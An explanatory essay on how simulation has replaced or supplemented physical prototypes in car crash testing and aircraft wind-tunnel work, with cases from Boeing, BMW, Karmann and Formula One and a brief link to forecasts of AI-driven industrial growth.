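# Simulation in place of physical prototypes: the record in aircraft and car development, and what it implies for AI-driven industry

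## What a prototype cycle is and which parts of it a computer can replace

A prototype is a physical version of a product, or of part of it, that a company builds before series production to find out how the design behaves. A prototype cycle is one round of designing, building and testing a prototype and learning from the result. Car and aircraft makers used to go through many of these cycles for every new model. Since the 1980s they have moved a growing share of the work to computer-aided engineering (CAE) software, which calculates how a design will behave, for instance how a car body folds in a crash or how air moves over a wing.

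Car and aircraft makers have an interest in replacing physical tests with simulation because testing is expensive. *Testing in engineering design* cites research that puts it at 30 to 50 per cent of total development cost. The record also bears on a newer argument about artificial intelligence. Some forecasters expect an industrial explosion, a period of accelerating growth in which automated factories build more and better automated factories. Its speed would depend partly on how much trial and error with real hardware AI systems could skip, and car and aircraft makers have about forty years of experience with skipping it.

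### One part, once around the cycle

A car's front rails are the two hollow steel beams that run forward from the cabin on either side of the engine. In a frontal crash they are supposed to crumple in a controlled way and absorb energy that would otherwise reach the passengers. Suppose an engineer in the mid-1980s wants to know whether a new rail does this.

The engineer first designs the rail, choosing a cross-section, a steel thickness and a spacing for the spot welds, which takes perhaps a few weeks. Building takes far longer, because how the rail folds depends on the engine beside it and the body behind it, so the engineer needs something close to a complete car. *Value Proposition Development of Early Stage Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis* (Alexander, 2009), an MIT thesis, describes these structural prototypes as hand-built vehicles that can cost more than $1 million each and become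 available perhaps halfway through development. Into the 1980s, development programmes commonly ran for five or six years, so the first crash test came two and a half to three years after the start. (Even a full-scale clay model, which has no working structure and is used mainly to judge the shape, takes about a month and costs up to $200,000.) Fitting the sensors and cameras takes days, and the crash lasts a fraction of a second. The engineers then study the film, propose a change, and wait for another car.

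In practice, the steps of this loop overlap. The design keeps changing while the workshop builds the prototype, so the finished car is already out of date. Tahera, Earl and Eckert, in *Integrating Physical and Virtual Testing to Improve Confidence in Product Design*, found that long procurement times and lengthy tests can force companies to start redesigning before they have the results.

An aircraft bracket is much easier to prototype. A workshop can machine one, bolt it into a frame and pull it until it breaks within days or weeks, because a test machine can apply loads similar to those in flight without the rest of the aircraft. So the length of a prototype cycle depends a lot on how much of the surrounding product must exist before a test is informative.

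On a computer, the engineer works with a finite element model of the car, which divides the structure into many small pieces so that software can compute their forces and movements together. To make the rail thicker, the engineer changes a number. BMW Group's *Hybrid homologation of the future* (2026) gives around 30 hours for a complex crash simulation on roughly 300 processors running in parallel. PSW, a German engineering firm, gives two days for simulating a detailed frontal impact. With some time added to prepare the model and read the results, one cycle takes days instead of months, and engineers can run many versions at once.

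BMW ran about 90,000 such simulations for its latest 7 Series. Over a programme of, say, four years, that would be about sixty a day. Crashing that many hand-built prototypes at $1 million per car would cost $90 billion, so the great majority of these runs cannot have replaced physical tests. Engineers used them to investigate additional questions that had previously been too expensive to test.

The computer removes the building step and turns testing into calculation. Engineers still do the designing and learning, although there are attempts to speed up this work too. BMW Group (2026) describes a project with the AI company Mistral to train models that analyse crash results faster.

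### What engineers use physical tests for

Whether a simulation can replace a physical test depends on why engineers want the test. They have four main reasons, and simulation has made much more progress on some than on others.

The easiest part to hand over to a computer is **comparing design options**, because there are quickly more of them than any workshop could build. *Methoden und Prozesse zur Kostensenkung* (Schulte-Frankenfeld, Brass and Pieck, 2007) gives an example from Karmann, a German company that developed and built cars. The belts and airbags for a front occupant had 15 main design variables, such as the size of the airbag's vent and when the airbag fires. With three settings for each, there are 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, combinations. A US safety rule required seven different crash cases for one side of the car, which brings the total to roughly 100 million. That is too many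 to simulate as well, so engineers use experience and statistical sampling to choose the informative ones.

Comparing designs also requires less accuracy than predicting their absolute performance. A model that makes every rail look ten per cent too strong will still usually rank two rails in the right order. Frank Bauer, who heads virtual crash work at BMW, says the company's simulations began as "a rough developer's tool for comparison purposes only". They produced reliable absolute figures later.

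Engineers also test to **supply numbers for the models**. Somebody has to measure how strong the steel is and at what load a spot weld tears, and without such measurements a simulation is guesswork. Three terms describe how a model is checked and adjusted. Verification means checking that the software solves its equations correctly, or, in the phrasing of ASME's *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)*, that the computational model fits its mathematical description. Validation means checking the predictions against physical measurements. Calibration, as the NPARC Alliance defines it for flow simulation, means adjusting the model's parameters so that it agrees better with experimental data. According to the alliance's glossary, even technical people often treat "verification" and "validation" as synonyms.

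Suppose a test crushes the rail by 300 millimetres where the model predicted 250, and the engineer calibrates the model by lowering its value for the steel's strength until it also gives 300. The model now matches that test because the engineer adjusted it to do so. Validation requires another test that wasn't used in the adjustment, since only that can show whether the model predicts anything.

BMW's experience shows how much a simulation can depend on these measurements. Dassault Systèmes' *Moving Towards Zero-Prototyping for Automotive Passive Safety* (2020) compares two simulations of the same offset frontal crash. In the earlier type of model, sheet metal and spot welds could bend but never tear. This model made the firewall, the panel between engine and passengers, 30 per cent stiffer than the newer model, which included tearing, and so made the car look safer than it was. To check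 the newer model's treatment of tearing, engineers pushed a hydraulic ram into a B-pillar, the post between the front and rear doors, at two millimetres per second until it failed completely, and compared the cracks with the predicted ones. Dassault sells the software, and its account of how well they matched is a sales document, but the case still shows that the better simulation depended on breaking real parts.

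A third reason is **proving compliance**. Certification, usually called homologation for cars, is official approval that a design meets the legal requirements. However accurate a simulation is, it can replace a certification test only if the authority accepts it as proof. BMW began developing a method for this in 2024. After an audit by the inspection company TÜV SÜD, Germany's motor transport authority has since recognised the simulations as equivalent to physical tests, but only for some of the tests required for approval.

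Of the purposes a prototype serves, simulation is worst at **revealing problems nobody thought to model**. Alexander reports that a carmaker changed a door seal well after production had started, to simplify assembly. The plant tested how hard the door was to close, but nobody checked wind noise until customers complained. A simulation of the closing door would also have missed the noise, because it would not include wind. A real car on the road is subject to all the physics, including effects nobody has thought to examine.

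Simulations do produce some surprises. Alexander notes that they show failures in places hidden from the cameras in a crash hall. But these are unexpected consequences of effects that somebody had already put into the model. Prototypes are also an unreliable way to detect problems. Workers assemble them by hand, more carefully than a factory would, and sometimes fit parts from an older car when the new ones don't exist yet. Two of the people Alexander interviewed each recalled a wind noise problem that the observer blamed on the prototype being unrepresentative. Both problems turned up again in production.

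### From mock-ups to simulating first

For most of the twentieth century, engineers drew parts on paper and checked that they fitted together by building a mock-up, a full-size model of wood or metal. Before an aircraft design went into production, engineers used the mock-up mainly to check that parts did not collide with each other or with cables and wiring.

Computers also entered car design through drawing. Computer History Museum's *Car Crash Simulation* dates General Motors' and IBM's DAC-1, an electronic sketchpad that could also control a milling machine, to 1964. According to Schulte-Frankenfeld and colleagues, analysts in the 1960s and 1970s mostly recalculated existing designs and struggled to get their results accepted. Commercial crash software grew out of DYNA3D, a program John Hallquist wrote at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in 1976 to study the impact of nuclear bombs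 dropped at low altitude. According to TECOSIM's *History of crash tests*, carmakers began applying the finite element method in the 1980s to single parts such as longitudinal beams, the same rails as in the example above. According to the Karmann engineers, crash calculations were dependable enough by the end of that decade to size a whole car body.

The best-known case in aircraft is the Boeing 777, which Boeing launched in 1990 and first flew in June 1994. Boeing's *Exhibit Gives First-Hand Look at How Computers Were Used* (1997) calls it the first airplane to be 100 per cent digitally designed and preassembled on a computer. Engineers defined every part as a three-dimensional solid in CATIA, a design program from Dassault Systèmes, and assembled the parts on screen to check for collisions. At the peak, 238 teams worked this way on about 2,200 workstations. IEEE Spectrum's *Boeing's Seventh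 Wonder* (1995) reports that Boeing made one exception to its rule against physical mock-ups, building a nose section to verify that the digital method worked and that people could move around inside as easily as the computer-generated human figure had.

It worked. Glende (1997), in *The Boeing 777*, reported 60 to 90 per cent fewer design changes and fitting problems than on the earlier 767. Glende was the programme's chief engineer for systems, so this is Boeing's assessment of its own project, but he also reported that development costs rose because the new tools and processes were expensive. The projected saving of 15 to 20 per cent in total programme cost came from less rework in the factory.

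The 777's designers had replaced the mock-up, which was used to check whether the parts fit. To find out whether the aircraft worked, Boeing did more physical testing than before. It built a $370 million laboratory to run the aircraft's systems together on the ground. It loaded one airframe until the wing broke, and put another through a simulated flight about every four minutes, day and night, to look for fatigue. Five aircraft took part in the flight tests.

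Later programmes did more of the work digitally. FlightGlobal reported that Boeing simulated the entire final assembly of the 787 before building the first aircraft. Some companies now also keep a digital twin, a model of one particular physical object that is updated with data from it. Carmakers now normally simulate before they build, and BMW runs thousands of virtual crashes a week.

### Fewer prototypes, fewer tests, shorter development

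People who write about this history, especially software vendors, tend to treat three separate claims as one: that companies build fewer prototypes, that they run fewer tests, and that they finish sooner. The evidence for each claim is different.

The best-supported claim is that simulation reduces the number of prototypes. Karmann's older process included a concept car and two or three successive series of prototypes. By 2007 its engineers were debating, project by project, whether they needed a concept car or even a single series. They could do without them for a variant of an existing car, but not yet for a completely new and innovative design.

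Building fewer prototypes does not necessarily mean running fewer tests. Dassault describes the BMW 6 Series Gran Coupé as BMW's first "zero-prototype" car for crash safety, but BMW still crash-tested early cars from the production line. At Karmann, component tests were becoming more important as whole prototypes disappeared. Requirements were also growing, and the number of load cases for belts and airbags in frontal crashes rose from 12 in 1996 to 26 in 2006. Karmann's spending on testing had fallen slightly in some areas and risen in others. Alexander points out that simulation can even add tests, when managers distrust a new method and also order the old, expensive experiment to check it.

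The claim that simulation shortens development is the hardest to judge. Simulation could plausibly save time by letting a company commit to production tooling earlier. Karmann used to wait for prototype tests before releasing the money for tooling, but came to release it on the strength of simulations, before the first physical test. The company's diagram shows development shrinking from 4–6 years to 2–3. Mobility Engineering's *EnginSoft Bringing Crash Simulation Forward with New Model-Design Programs* quotes a software supplier as saying that development time fell from four years to 18 months. Neither is a measured average for the industry, and other things changed over the same period, notably that design and engineering teams came to work in parallel instead of one after the other. Heavy use of simulation evidently doesn't guarantee speed either, since *Collaboration between conceptual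 design phase, CAD-modelling and crash simulation in automotive engineering* (2026) still describes slow development, compared with carmakers elsewhere, as a pressing problem of the German industry.

Releasing the tooling early is also risky. If the first physical test then exposes a problem, the manufacturer may have to alter finished production tools, and Alexander cites studies in which the cost of fixing a problem rises as much as tenfold with each development phase that passes before anyone finds it. Some waits stay just as long even when crash results arrive sooner. According to Alexander, the presses that stamp a car's outer panels take two or three years to build.

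## Airflow simulation and the wind tunnel

An aircraft maker can test the shape of a wing with a scale model instead of a full aircraft. The model sits in a wind tunnel, where a large fan drives air past it while instruments measure the forces on it. This makes the prototype cycle much shorter than for a crash-tested car, but still slow. According to a Boeing release of June 2003 about the airliner that became the 787, a tunnel model takes nearly four months to build. The one then under construction was about 2.2 metres long, with tolerances often within 0.15 millimetres, and machinists made much of it by hand.

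Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) calculates the forces instead. It has taken over much of the work of shaping wings for cruising flight, but it is still poor at predicting when a wing will stall, which means losing lift because the air no longer follows the wing's surface. The difference comes from turbulence and the way engineers avoid computing it.

### From a shape to a force

An engineer starts with the geometry, a three-dimensional computer model of the aircraft's outer surface. Leaving out small parts can cause large errors. Slats, the movable panels along a wing's front edge, are held by brackets. *High-Lift Prediction Workshops* (Rumsey, 2024) reports that near stall these brackets cause wedge-shaped patches of disturbed flow further back on the wing. Most simulations that left out the brackets predicted that lift would keep rising well past the angle at which the wing should have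 stalled.

Software then divides the air around the aircraft into a mesh of small cells, which are thinnest near the surface, where the air slows to a standstill within a very short distance. The mesh also has to extend far enough that its edges don't disturb the flow. For one test case, the High Lift Prediction Workshop's *Committee Summary* (2024) specifies a block of air 3.3 kilometres long around an airliner.

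The program then applies the Navier–Stokes equations to every cell. They express the conservation of mass, momentum and energy in a fluid. For air at low speed, the momentum equation is

ρ(∂u/∂t + u·∇u) = −∇p + μ∇²u

where u is the velocity, p the pressure, ρ the density and μ the viscosity. This is Newton's second law for a small parcel of air. The left side is mass times acceleration, and the right side is the push of the surrounding pressure plus the friction between neighbouring layers. At an airliner's cruising speed the density varies too, and the equations get longer.

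Close to the wing, the air breaks up into constantly changing eddies of many sizes. Engineers usually care only about average lift and drag, so the standard method, RANS (Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes), solves for the average flow. It splits the velocity at each point into an average U and a fluctuation u′, then averages the equations.

The average flow doesn't obey the original equations, because they contain products of velocities, and the average of a product differs from the product of the averages. Suppose the air at some point alternates between 90 and 110 metres per second. The average is 100, and its square is 10,000, but the average of the two squares is 10,100. The missing 100 is the average of u′², the square of the fluctuation, and it represents a real effect of the eddies on the average flow. In three dimensions there are six such terms, called the Reynolds stresses. Mathematicians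 can derive equations for them, but those contain products of three fluctuations, which need further equations of their own, and so on without end.

A turbulence model has to supply the missing terms. Most models treat the eddies as if they made the air more viscous, since eddies, like viscosity, mix fast air with slow air. The Spalart–Allmaras model, the usual choice at the workshops Rumsey describes, calculates this extra viscosity with one additional equation. The constants in such models are calibrated largely against measurements of simple flows, so the accuracy of RANS depends on how much the flow over the wing resembles those flows.

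To solve the equations, the program starts from a guess, checks how badly each cell violates them, adjusts the values and repeats until the errors are tiny. It then adds up pressure and friction over the surface to get the forces. Engineers express lift as a lift coefficient, which is the lift divided by the wing area and by ½ρV², where ρ is the air density and V is the flight speed. This lets them compare a model with a full-size aircraft.

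### Why nobody computes all the turbulence

A computer could in principle skip the averaging and follow every eddy. The amount of computation this takes depends on the Reynolds number, Re = ρVL/μ, which measures how strongly the air's momentum outweighs friction. Here ρ is the air's density, V is its speed past the wing, μ is its viscosity, and L is a length such as the distance from the front of the wing to the back. For a wing measuring seven metres from front to back, at a landing speed of 70 metres per second, the Reynolds number is about 33 million.

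Large eddies break up into smaller ones until friction smooths them out. According to Andrey Kolmogorov's theory of turbulence, the ratio between the largest and smallest eddies grows as Re^(3/4), where Re is the Reynolds number. The simulation's cells must be small enough to capture the smallest eddies in all three dimensions, so the number of cells grows as Re^(9/4). Smaller cells also need shorter time steps, so the number of steps grows as Re^(3/4). The total computation therefore grows as Re³, and a tenfold increase in Reynolds number requires a thousand times as much computing.

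At a Reynolds number of 30 million, Re^(9/4) gives about 70 million billion cells. This crude estimate is probably too high for a wing, because turbulence fills only a thin layer over most of its surface. Rumsey reports that the detailed meshes participants brought to a 2022 workshop typically had 150 to 600 million points. But even a thousandth of the estimate would be about 100,000 times the upper end of that range.

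Large-eddy simulation (LES) is a compromise that computes the large eddies, which depend on the shape of the aircraft, and models only the small ones, which are more alike from one flow to another. This still takes a lot of computation near the surface, where even the important eddies are tiny. Wall-modelled LES therefore uses a simplified formula for the air closest to the wing, and hybrid methods switch to RANS there.

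These methods still take a lot of computing time. *High Performance Computing at Boeing* (Gablonsky, 2024) lists four runs for an aircraft without ice, apparently on finer and finer meshes, that took 140, 1,250, 10,000 and 73,000 hours on graphics processors. Capturing the roughness of ice on the wing takes 16 times as much computing. Boeing relied on Frontier, a US government supercomputer, partly to find out how fine a mesh has to be before the answer stops changing.

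### From 77 wings to 11

The best-known figures on how much tunnel work CFD has replaced come from Boeing. In *Testimony of Michael Garrett*, Garrett (2006), then Boeing's director of airplane performance, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had tested 77 wings in wind tunnels for the 767 and 11 for the 787 some 25 years later. *Contributions of CFD to the 787* (Ball, 2008) has a chart with the same two numbers, and 38, 18 and 11 for aircraft in between. The chart also shows that the number of CFD runs grew sixtyfold as the number of wings fell.

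Boeing's press releases give a lower starting point. In the 2003 release, Mike Bair, who ran the 787 programme, spoke of "more than 50 different wing configurations" for the 767. In a May 2004 release, Boeing said it had tested as many as 60 wing designs in wind tunnels in the past, without naming the 767. "More than 50" is an odd way to describe 77 but is consistent with it, while "as many as 60" is not, unless that figure excludes the 767. Boeing hasn't explained the difference. The chart may count modified versions of a wing that the releases leave out, but that is a guess. The choice of starting point makes little difference, since the fall to 11 is 78 per cent from 50 and 86 per cent from 77.

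The number of wings tested does not show how much testing was done. The 2004 release forecast more than 15,000 hours of wind-tunnel time for the 787, equal to running one tunnel nonstop for 625 days. Ball's map of the tunnels Boeing used for its airliners has nine locations, from Seattle to Gifu in Japan. The wings needed tests at low speed with flaps and slats in many positions, and Boeing planned further tests for noise, icing, flutter (a violent vibration of the wing) and propulsion. These releases give no comparable total for the 767, so it isn't clear whether the hours fell at all. *Validation and Minimizing CFD Uncertainty for Commercial Aircraft Applications* (Tinoco, 2009) prints the wing chart under the claim that tunnel testing for developing the aircraft's outer shape fell by 50 per cent. By Boeing's account, then, the number of wings tested fell by more than four fifths, while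 the testing used to develop the shape fell by half.

Part of the explanation is that a tunnel is cheap to use once the model exists. Ball (2003), in *The Impact of Computational Fluid Dynamics On Commercial Aircraft Development*, weighs the cost of the first simulation against the cost of all the later ones. The first data point from a tunnel takes months of model building, but operators can then test a whole range of angles in minutes. With CFD, the first result comes quickly, but each further one takes about as long. Ball's comparison extends to more than 30,000 simulations. In 2003, a single solution of the kind Boeing wanted for calculating loads took ten hours, so running 30,000 one after another would have taken 34 years. Computers have since become far faster, and neural networks trained on earlier solutions may lower the cost per result further, but engineers have also moved to more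 demanding simulations.

Boeing did skip the wind tunnel for some narrower jobs. When it fitted two later engines to the 777, it designed the nacelles (the housings around the engines) using only CFD, according to Ball's 2003 presentation. Boeing saved $150,000 for each nacelle configuration it didn't test.

CFD also changed how Boeing looked for a good wing, a change that Tinoco, a Boeing aerodynamicist, says was driven by "desperation". In the 1980s, the old method of cutting a wing, testing it and trying again no longer met the company's drag targets. Engineers turned to inverse design, in which they specify the pressure they want over the wing and the software works out a shape that produces it. They used this for the 777. When inverse design also fell short on a four-engine project in the 1990s, Boeing adopted software that searches for the shape with the least drag, and used it on the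 787. Some of the fall from 77 to 11 therefore reflects better ways of choosing candidates, as well as better predictions of how each would perform. Boeing could also build on results from its earlier wings.

### Why cruise is the easy part

In cruise, air follows the surface of the wing nearly all the way to the back edge, which engineers call attached flow. The turbulent layer next to the surface is thin, and the shape of the wing largely determines the pressure around it. The layer also resembles the simple flows that engineers used to calibrate the turbulence models, so an error in the model has a limited effect on the results.

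Boeing didn't even need RANS for much of this work. In 2009 it ran tens of thousands of cases a year with TRANAIR, a program that treats most of the air as frictionless and calculates the thin layer near the surface separately. It ran thousands with each of its main RANS programs. Tinoco reports that engineers added a single constant to all the drag figures from a program to bring them closer to the wind tunnel measurements. They then relied on the differences between designs, which, as in crash simulation, are easier to predict accurately than the absolute values.

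There is good evidence that these predictions work even when they are made before the test. For the third Drag Prediction Workshop, in 2006, aerodynamicists from many organisations calculated how much drag a new fairing, a smooth cover over the joint between wing and body, would save on a model airliner. Some of the codes predicted a large bubble of separated flow (air that has come away from the surface). Tinoco set those results aside because their pressure patterns looked wrong. NASA tested the model in October 2007, at least a year after the last calculation, and the measurement confirmed the prediction from the remaining codes. The forecast did, however, need an expert to decide which results to believe.

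The agreement ends a little beyond cruise. A typical case in these workshops has a lift coefficient of 0.50. *AVIATION 2024 Touch Base* (2024), from the Drag Prediction Workshop series hosted by the American aerospace institute AIAA, shows that results from the seventh workshop, in 2022, were consistent up to about 0.61, where the aircraft starts to pitch up, and varied significantly after that. The organisers had first shifted the curves to match the measurements near cruise, so the results agree more on trends than on absolute values. For the eighth workshop, scheduled for June 2026, the AIAA set up one group to study the sources of the scatter and another to study buffet. Buffet is a shaking that begins when shock waves on the wing make the flow separate, and it limits how fast and how high an airliner can fly.

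Tunnel measurements also have errors. The walls and the model's support disturb the flow, and most tunnels run at a much lower Reynolds number than the aircraft does in flight. Tinoco recalls a Boeing team that spent nearly a year trying to make CFD match the position of a shock wave. Close agreement was never likely, because the position at that condition depended strongly on the exact speed and angle.

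### Near stall

An airliner lands slowly, with its nose up and its slats and flaps extended, and its maximum lift determines how slowly it can safely fly. As the wing's angle to the oncoming air increases, air begins to separate from parts of the wing. The separated flow contains eddies about as large as the separated region, and these behave very differently from the thin layers of air used to calibrate the model. If the model puts the start of separation in the wrong place, its pressure over the wing will also be wrong, which further affects where it predicts separation.

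Near stall, RANS programs can reach different answers for the same wing depending on the initial guess. Rumsey found that when they got the total lift about right, it was typically for the wrong reasons. They predicted too much separation on the outer wing and too little near the body, and the two errors partly cancelled, so a check of total lift alone would have appeared to validate the simulation.

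The fifth High-Lift Prediction Workshop, held in August 2024, is the latest with published results. Participants simulated versions of the same model airliner, from a plain wing and body to a full landing configuration. The organisers measured the scatter among the lift coefficients as 2√3 times their standard deviation, which equals the full range if the results are spread evenly.

| Method | Slats only, low angle | Slats only, near maximum lift | Full landing configuration, low angle | Full landing configuration, near maximum lift |
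|---|---|---|---|---|
| RANS | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Hybrid RANS/LES | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Wall-modelled LES | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

An airliner in landing configuration has a maximum lift coefficient of about 2.5, so a scatter of 0.47 is nearly a fifth of it. The organisers expect two wind tunnels to agree within about 0.01. All the RANS submissions also showed false patches of separated flow behind the slat brackets, while all the large-eddy and hybrid submissions gave more realistic flow patterns past stall.

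The median LES result matched the measurements very closely for the wing with slats alone. Every method became less accurate when the flap was added. With the flap out, RANS and hybrid methods tended to predict too little lift at low angles of attack, while a group of the LES entries predicted too much. The organisers saw no general reduction in scatter among predictions near maximum lift over three workshops.

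Agreement between codes is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. On a simple wing and body at 11 degrees, carefully run RANS codes with the same turbulence model agreed within 0.004 in lift coefficient, while the LES codes differed by about 0.1. No tunnel data existed for that case. The agreement among the RANS codes verified that they solve the same equations correctly, but they would all share any error in the turbulence model.

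NASA has been funding work on LES that aims to predict maximum lift within 5 per cent. Coleman, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Scale-Resolving Simulations for Aircraft High-Lift Applications*, report substantial progress, but also that nobody had yet demonstrated a true prediction with wall-modelled LES on a representative shape that the field hadn't already used for validation. The groups in the recent workshops had discussed their work with each other for a year beforehand, so their results weren't really blind. The method was often worse than RANS at low angles, still needed experts to set up the mesh, and took too much computing to use for optimising a design. Some participants thought that replacing certification flight tests with such calculations was still very far off.

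Improving the simulations has created work for wind tunnels. *Advancing CFD Vision 2030* (Slotnick, 2021) describes about a dozen organisations in five countries that build and test models of one standard airliner to provide data for checking simulations. The paper's plan for high-lift flow ends with simulating a complete flight manoeuvre, 15 or more years ahead. New aircraft shapes also lead to new tests. NASA and Boeing tested a long, thin, flexible wing in a tunnel in 2024 and used the measurements to refine NASA's simulations before a second set of tests in 2025.

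### Formula One without a wind tunnel

Aircraft makers still use wind tunnels, although some engineers have argued that CFD can replace them altogether, and some makers come close to doing so. *Aircraft Designs Test the Limits of Regulation, CFD Software Simulation* (Godofsky, 2016) quotes Clay Harden of the business-jet maker Gulfstream, who said that the industry was designing entire aircraft with CFD and using tunnel and flight tests only to validate the models. Engineers went into those tests expecting small differences, but Harden said that "we are often wrong."

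Nick Wirth's company designed the Virgin team's car for the 2010 Formula One season using CFD and no wind tunnel. The car was several seconds a lap slower than the fastest and scored no points, and Virgin finished last of the twelve teams. The next car, designed the same way, did no better. During 2011 the team parted with Wirth and arranged to use McLaren's facilities, including a wind tunnel.

Virgin's poor results are weak evidence against CFD, because the team was new and had a small budget. The other two newcomers that year also scored no points, and one of them, Lotus, had used a tunnel and was only somewhat faster. Some of Virgin's problems had nothing to do with airflow. For instance, the car's original fuel tank was too small to be sure of finishing some races at full power. The car does show that a team could design a raceable Formula One car without a tunnel, though there is no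 sign that this gave it an advantage. A fair test would need two teams with similar money and experience, one with a tunnel and one without.

In 2022 the problem affected experienced Formula One teams that had both airflow simulation and wind tunnels. New rules brought back shaped undersides, which speed up the air beneath a car and so suck it towards the road. When the cars first ran at speed, many began to bounce violently on the straights. The suction pulls the car down, which narrows the gap beneath it and increases the suction, until the air can no longer flow through properly. The suction then collapses, the car springs up, the flow recovers, and the cycle repeats several times a second. Mercedes, which had won the previous eight team championships, was among the worst affected and won one race that year.

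Wind-tunnel tests also failed to reveal the bouncing, so CFD was not solely at fault. The rules limited tunnel models to 60 per cent of full size and the air to 180 kilometres per hour, well below the speeds at which the bouncing was worst. The tunnel rig also controls the model's height, and a routine CFD run keeps the car at a fixed height, whereas a real car moves on its tyres and suspension. To reproduce the bouncing, engineers would have had to compute the changing airflow and the car's movement together, and the rules capped how much computing they could use. The teams' earlier experience came mostly from flat-bottomed cars. But racing engineers had known about this kind of bouncing since the late 1970s, so teams could have looked for it, and the limits on testing explain only part of why so many were surprised. The bouncing appeared within the first days of running real cars on a track.

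## Crash simulation and the destroyed test car

A crash test destroys a car in about a tenth of a second and gives one result, whereas operators can test the same wind-tunnel model at hundreds of angles. Carmakers therefore have a strong reason to simulate crashes instead, and they now run thousands or tens of thousands of simulations for each new model. Yet the number of real cars they crash per model does not seem to have fallen since the early 1990s, mainly because safety requirements have multiplied. Simulations are also still unreliable for some parts of a crash.

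### One microsecond at a time

Crash programs use a method called explicit finite element analysis. Engineers divide the car's sheet metal into small flat pieces, called shell elements, which meet at points called nodes. The program gives each node a share of the car's mass, sets the whole car moving towards the barrier, and then repeats five steps until the crash is over:

1. From the positions of the nodes, it works out how much each element has stretched, sheared or bent.
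2. It converts this deformation into forces, using a formula for the material. For steel, the formula has to include the permanent bending that absorbs most of the energy. If an element deforms beyond a set limit, the program can delete it, which leaves a tear in the metal.
3. It looks for surfaces that have touched. Where a node has passed slightly through another surface, the program pushes it back with a force that grows with the overlap.
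4. It adds up the forces on each node and divides by the node's mass to get its acceleration.
5. It uses the acceleration to update the node's velocity and position, and moves the clock forward by one time step.

Engineers call the method explicit because it calculates each new position directly from known values. Implicit methods solve a large set of equations for all the nodes together. They can take much longer time steps, but they work poorly for crashes, where metal keeps buckling and parts keep colliding.

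The explicit method works only if the time step is very short. To see why, take a thin strip of steel divided into elements of length L. Treat each node as a mass m = ρAL and each element as a spring of stiffness k = EA/L, where ρ is the density of steel, A is the strip's cross-section and E is the elastic stiffness of steel. The strip vibrates fastest when neighbouring nodes move in opposite directions. If one node has moved by x and both its neighbours by −x, the springs on either side have each changed length by 2x, and together they push the node back with a force of 4kx. Its acceleration is

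a = −4kx/m = −4c²x/L², where c = √(E/ρ)

and c is the speed of sound in the strip. The program calculates the node's next position by letting it continue at its previous velocity and correcting for the acceleration over the time step Δt:

x_next = 2x − x_previous + aΔt²

If Δt equals L/c, the last term is −4x. A node that was at −x one step ago and is now at x will then return to −x, then to x, and so on, in swings of constant size. With a longer step, each correction overshoots by more than the last, and the swings grow until the results are meaningless. The largest stable time step is therefore

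Δt = L/c

This limit also has a physical explanation. In one step a node affects only the elements attached to it, so a calculated disturbance can spread by only one element per step. A disturbance in real steel spreads at the speed of sound, so if the step were longer than the limit, the real disturbance would travel farther than the calculated one.

Sound travels through steel at about 5,000 metres per second, so it crosses a 5-millimetre element in about one microsecond. That is the longest time step the element allows, and at that step a crash lasting 100 milliseconds takes 100,000 steps. The smallest element in the car sets the step for all the others. Engineers sometimes make the smallest elements artificially heavy, which slows the sound in them and allows a longer step but introduces a small error. *FEM CRASH* (Scharnhorst, 1988) describes car models with about 10,000 elements and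 about 40,000 time steps. If the simulated crash lasted 100 milliseconds, each step was 2.5 microseconds, which corresponds to elements about 12 millimetres long.

### From 5,555 elements to ten million

One of the main commercial crash programs, PAM-CRASH, came out of research for the aerospace and nuclear industries. Eberhard Haug, who co-founded its developer, ESI Group, recalls that at an engineers' meeting in Stuttgart in May 1978 he presented a simulation of a fighter plane hitting a nuclear power plant. German carmakers took notice, and over the next few years they simulated single parts, then quarters and halves of car bodies, and all seven joined a project to test two commercial programs.

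By 1986 ESI could simulate the frontal crash of a complete Volkswagen Polo body overnight. The model had 5,555 shell elements and 106 beams. According to Haug, once a run took less than a day, engineers could improve a body by changing the design after each result.

Models of this size were crude. In Route Fifty's *System runs crashes for safety's sake* (1997), a crash researcher said that simulations with 28,000 elements had looked blocky and been inaccurate. One reason is that a flat element cannot follow a fold narrower than itself, and a crumpling front rail forms folds only a few centimetres wide. According to Mercedes-Benz's *Passive safety* (2011), the model of the company's 1980s compact saloon had 25,000 elements, 25 millimetres long. The model of the C-Class on sale in 2011 had about two million, 3 millimetres long.

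Halving the length of the elements quadruples the number needed to cover the same surface and doubles the number of time steps, so the computation grows eightfold. By this rule, going from 25 to 3 millimetres should multiply the number of elements by about 70, close to the actual factor of 80. Because the time step also shrank, the total computation grew more than 600-fold. TECOSIM, a German company that runs crash simulations for carmakers, now puts a typical model at about ten million elements.

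Carmakers have used most of the gains in computing power for this extra detail and for running more simulations at once. The wait for a single result has hardly changed in forty years. The Polo simulation ran overnight in 1986, and a complex BMW crash simulation in 2026 takes about 30 hours on roughly 300 processors, or 9,000 processor-hours. If all 90,000 simulations for the latest 7 Series had been that large, they would have occupied about 23,000 processors continuously for four years. Many were probably smaller, so this is an upper limit.

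Once the car has been built, a physical crash test doesn't take much longer than that. Ford needed four days to set up each test of its B-MAX, a small family car (Ford, 2012).

### A hundred times as many simulations

TECOSIM says that developing a new car took around 250 simulated crashes in 1992 and takes about 25,000 today. Over the same period, physical crash tests for each type approval rose from about 100 to between 120 and 180. These are round numbers, and TECOSIM doesn't explain how it arrived at them. But TECOSIM sells simulations, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how many physical tests remain.

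The academic study closest to the question is *Crash simulation evolution and its impact on R&D in the automotive applications* by Spethmann, Herstatt and Thomke (2009). They interviewed 29 experts from all the major German carmakers and from American universities, and divided 35 years of crash simulation into five phases. Each phase profoundly changed either productivity or engineers' ability to solve problems. The interviews are better evidence of how engineers' work changed than of how many test cars they crashed.

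Thomke had also taken part in a survey that counted prototypes. *Capturing the Real Value of Innovation Tools*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that the number of physical prototypes per project did not fall significantly in 72 car projects in the United States, Europe and Japan between 1980 and 1999. Western carmakers built at least as many prototypes as Japanese carmakers did, even though they used more detailed crash models. The survey covered all working prototypes, including those not used in crash tests.

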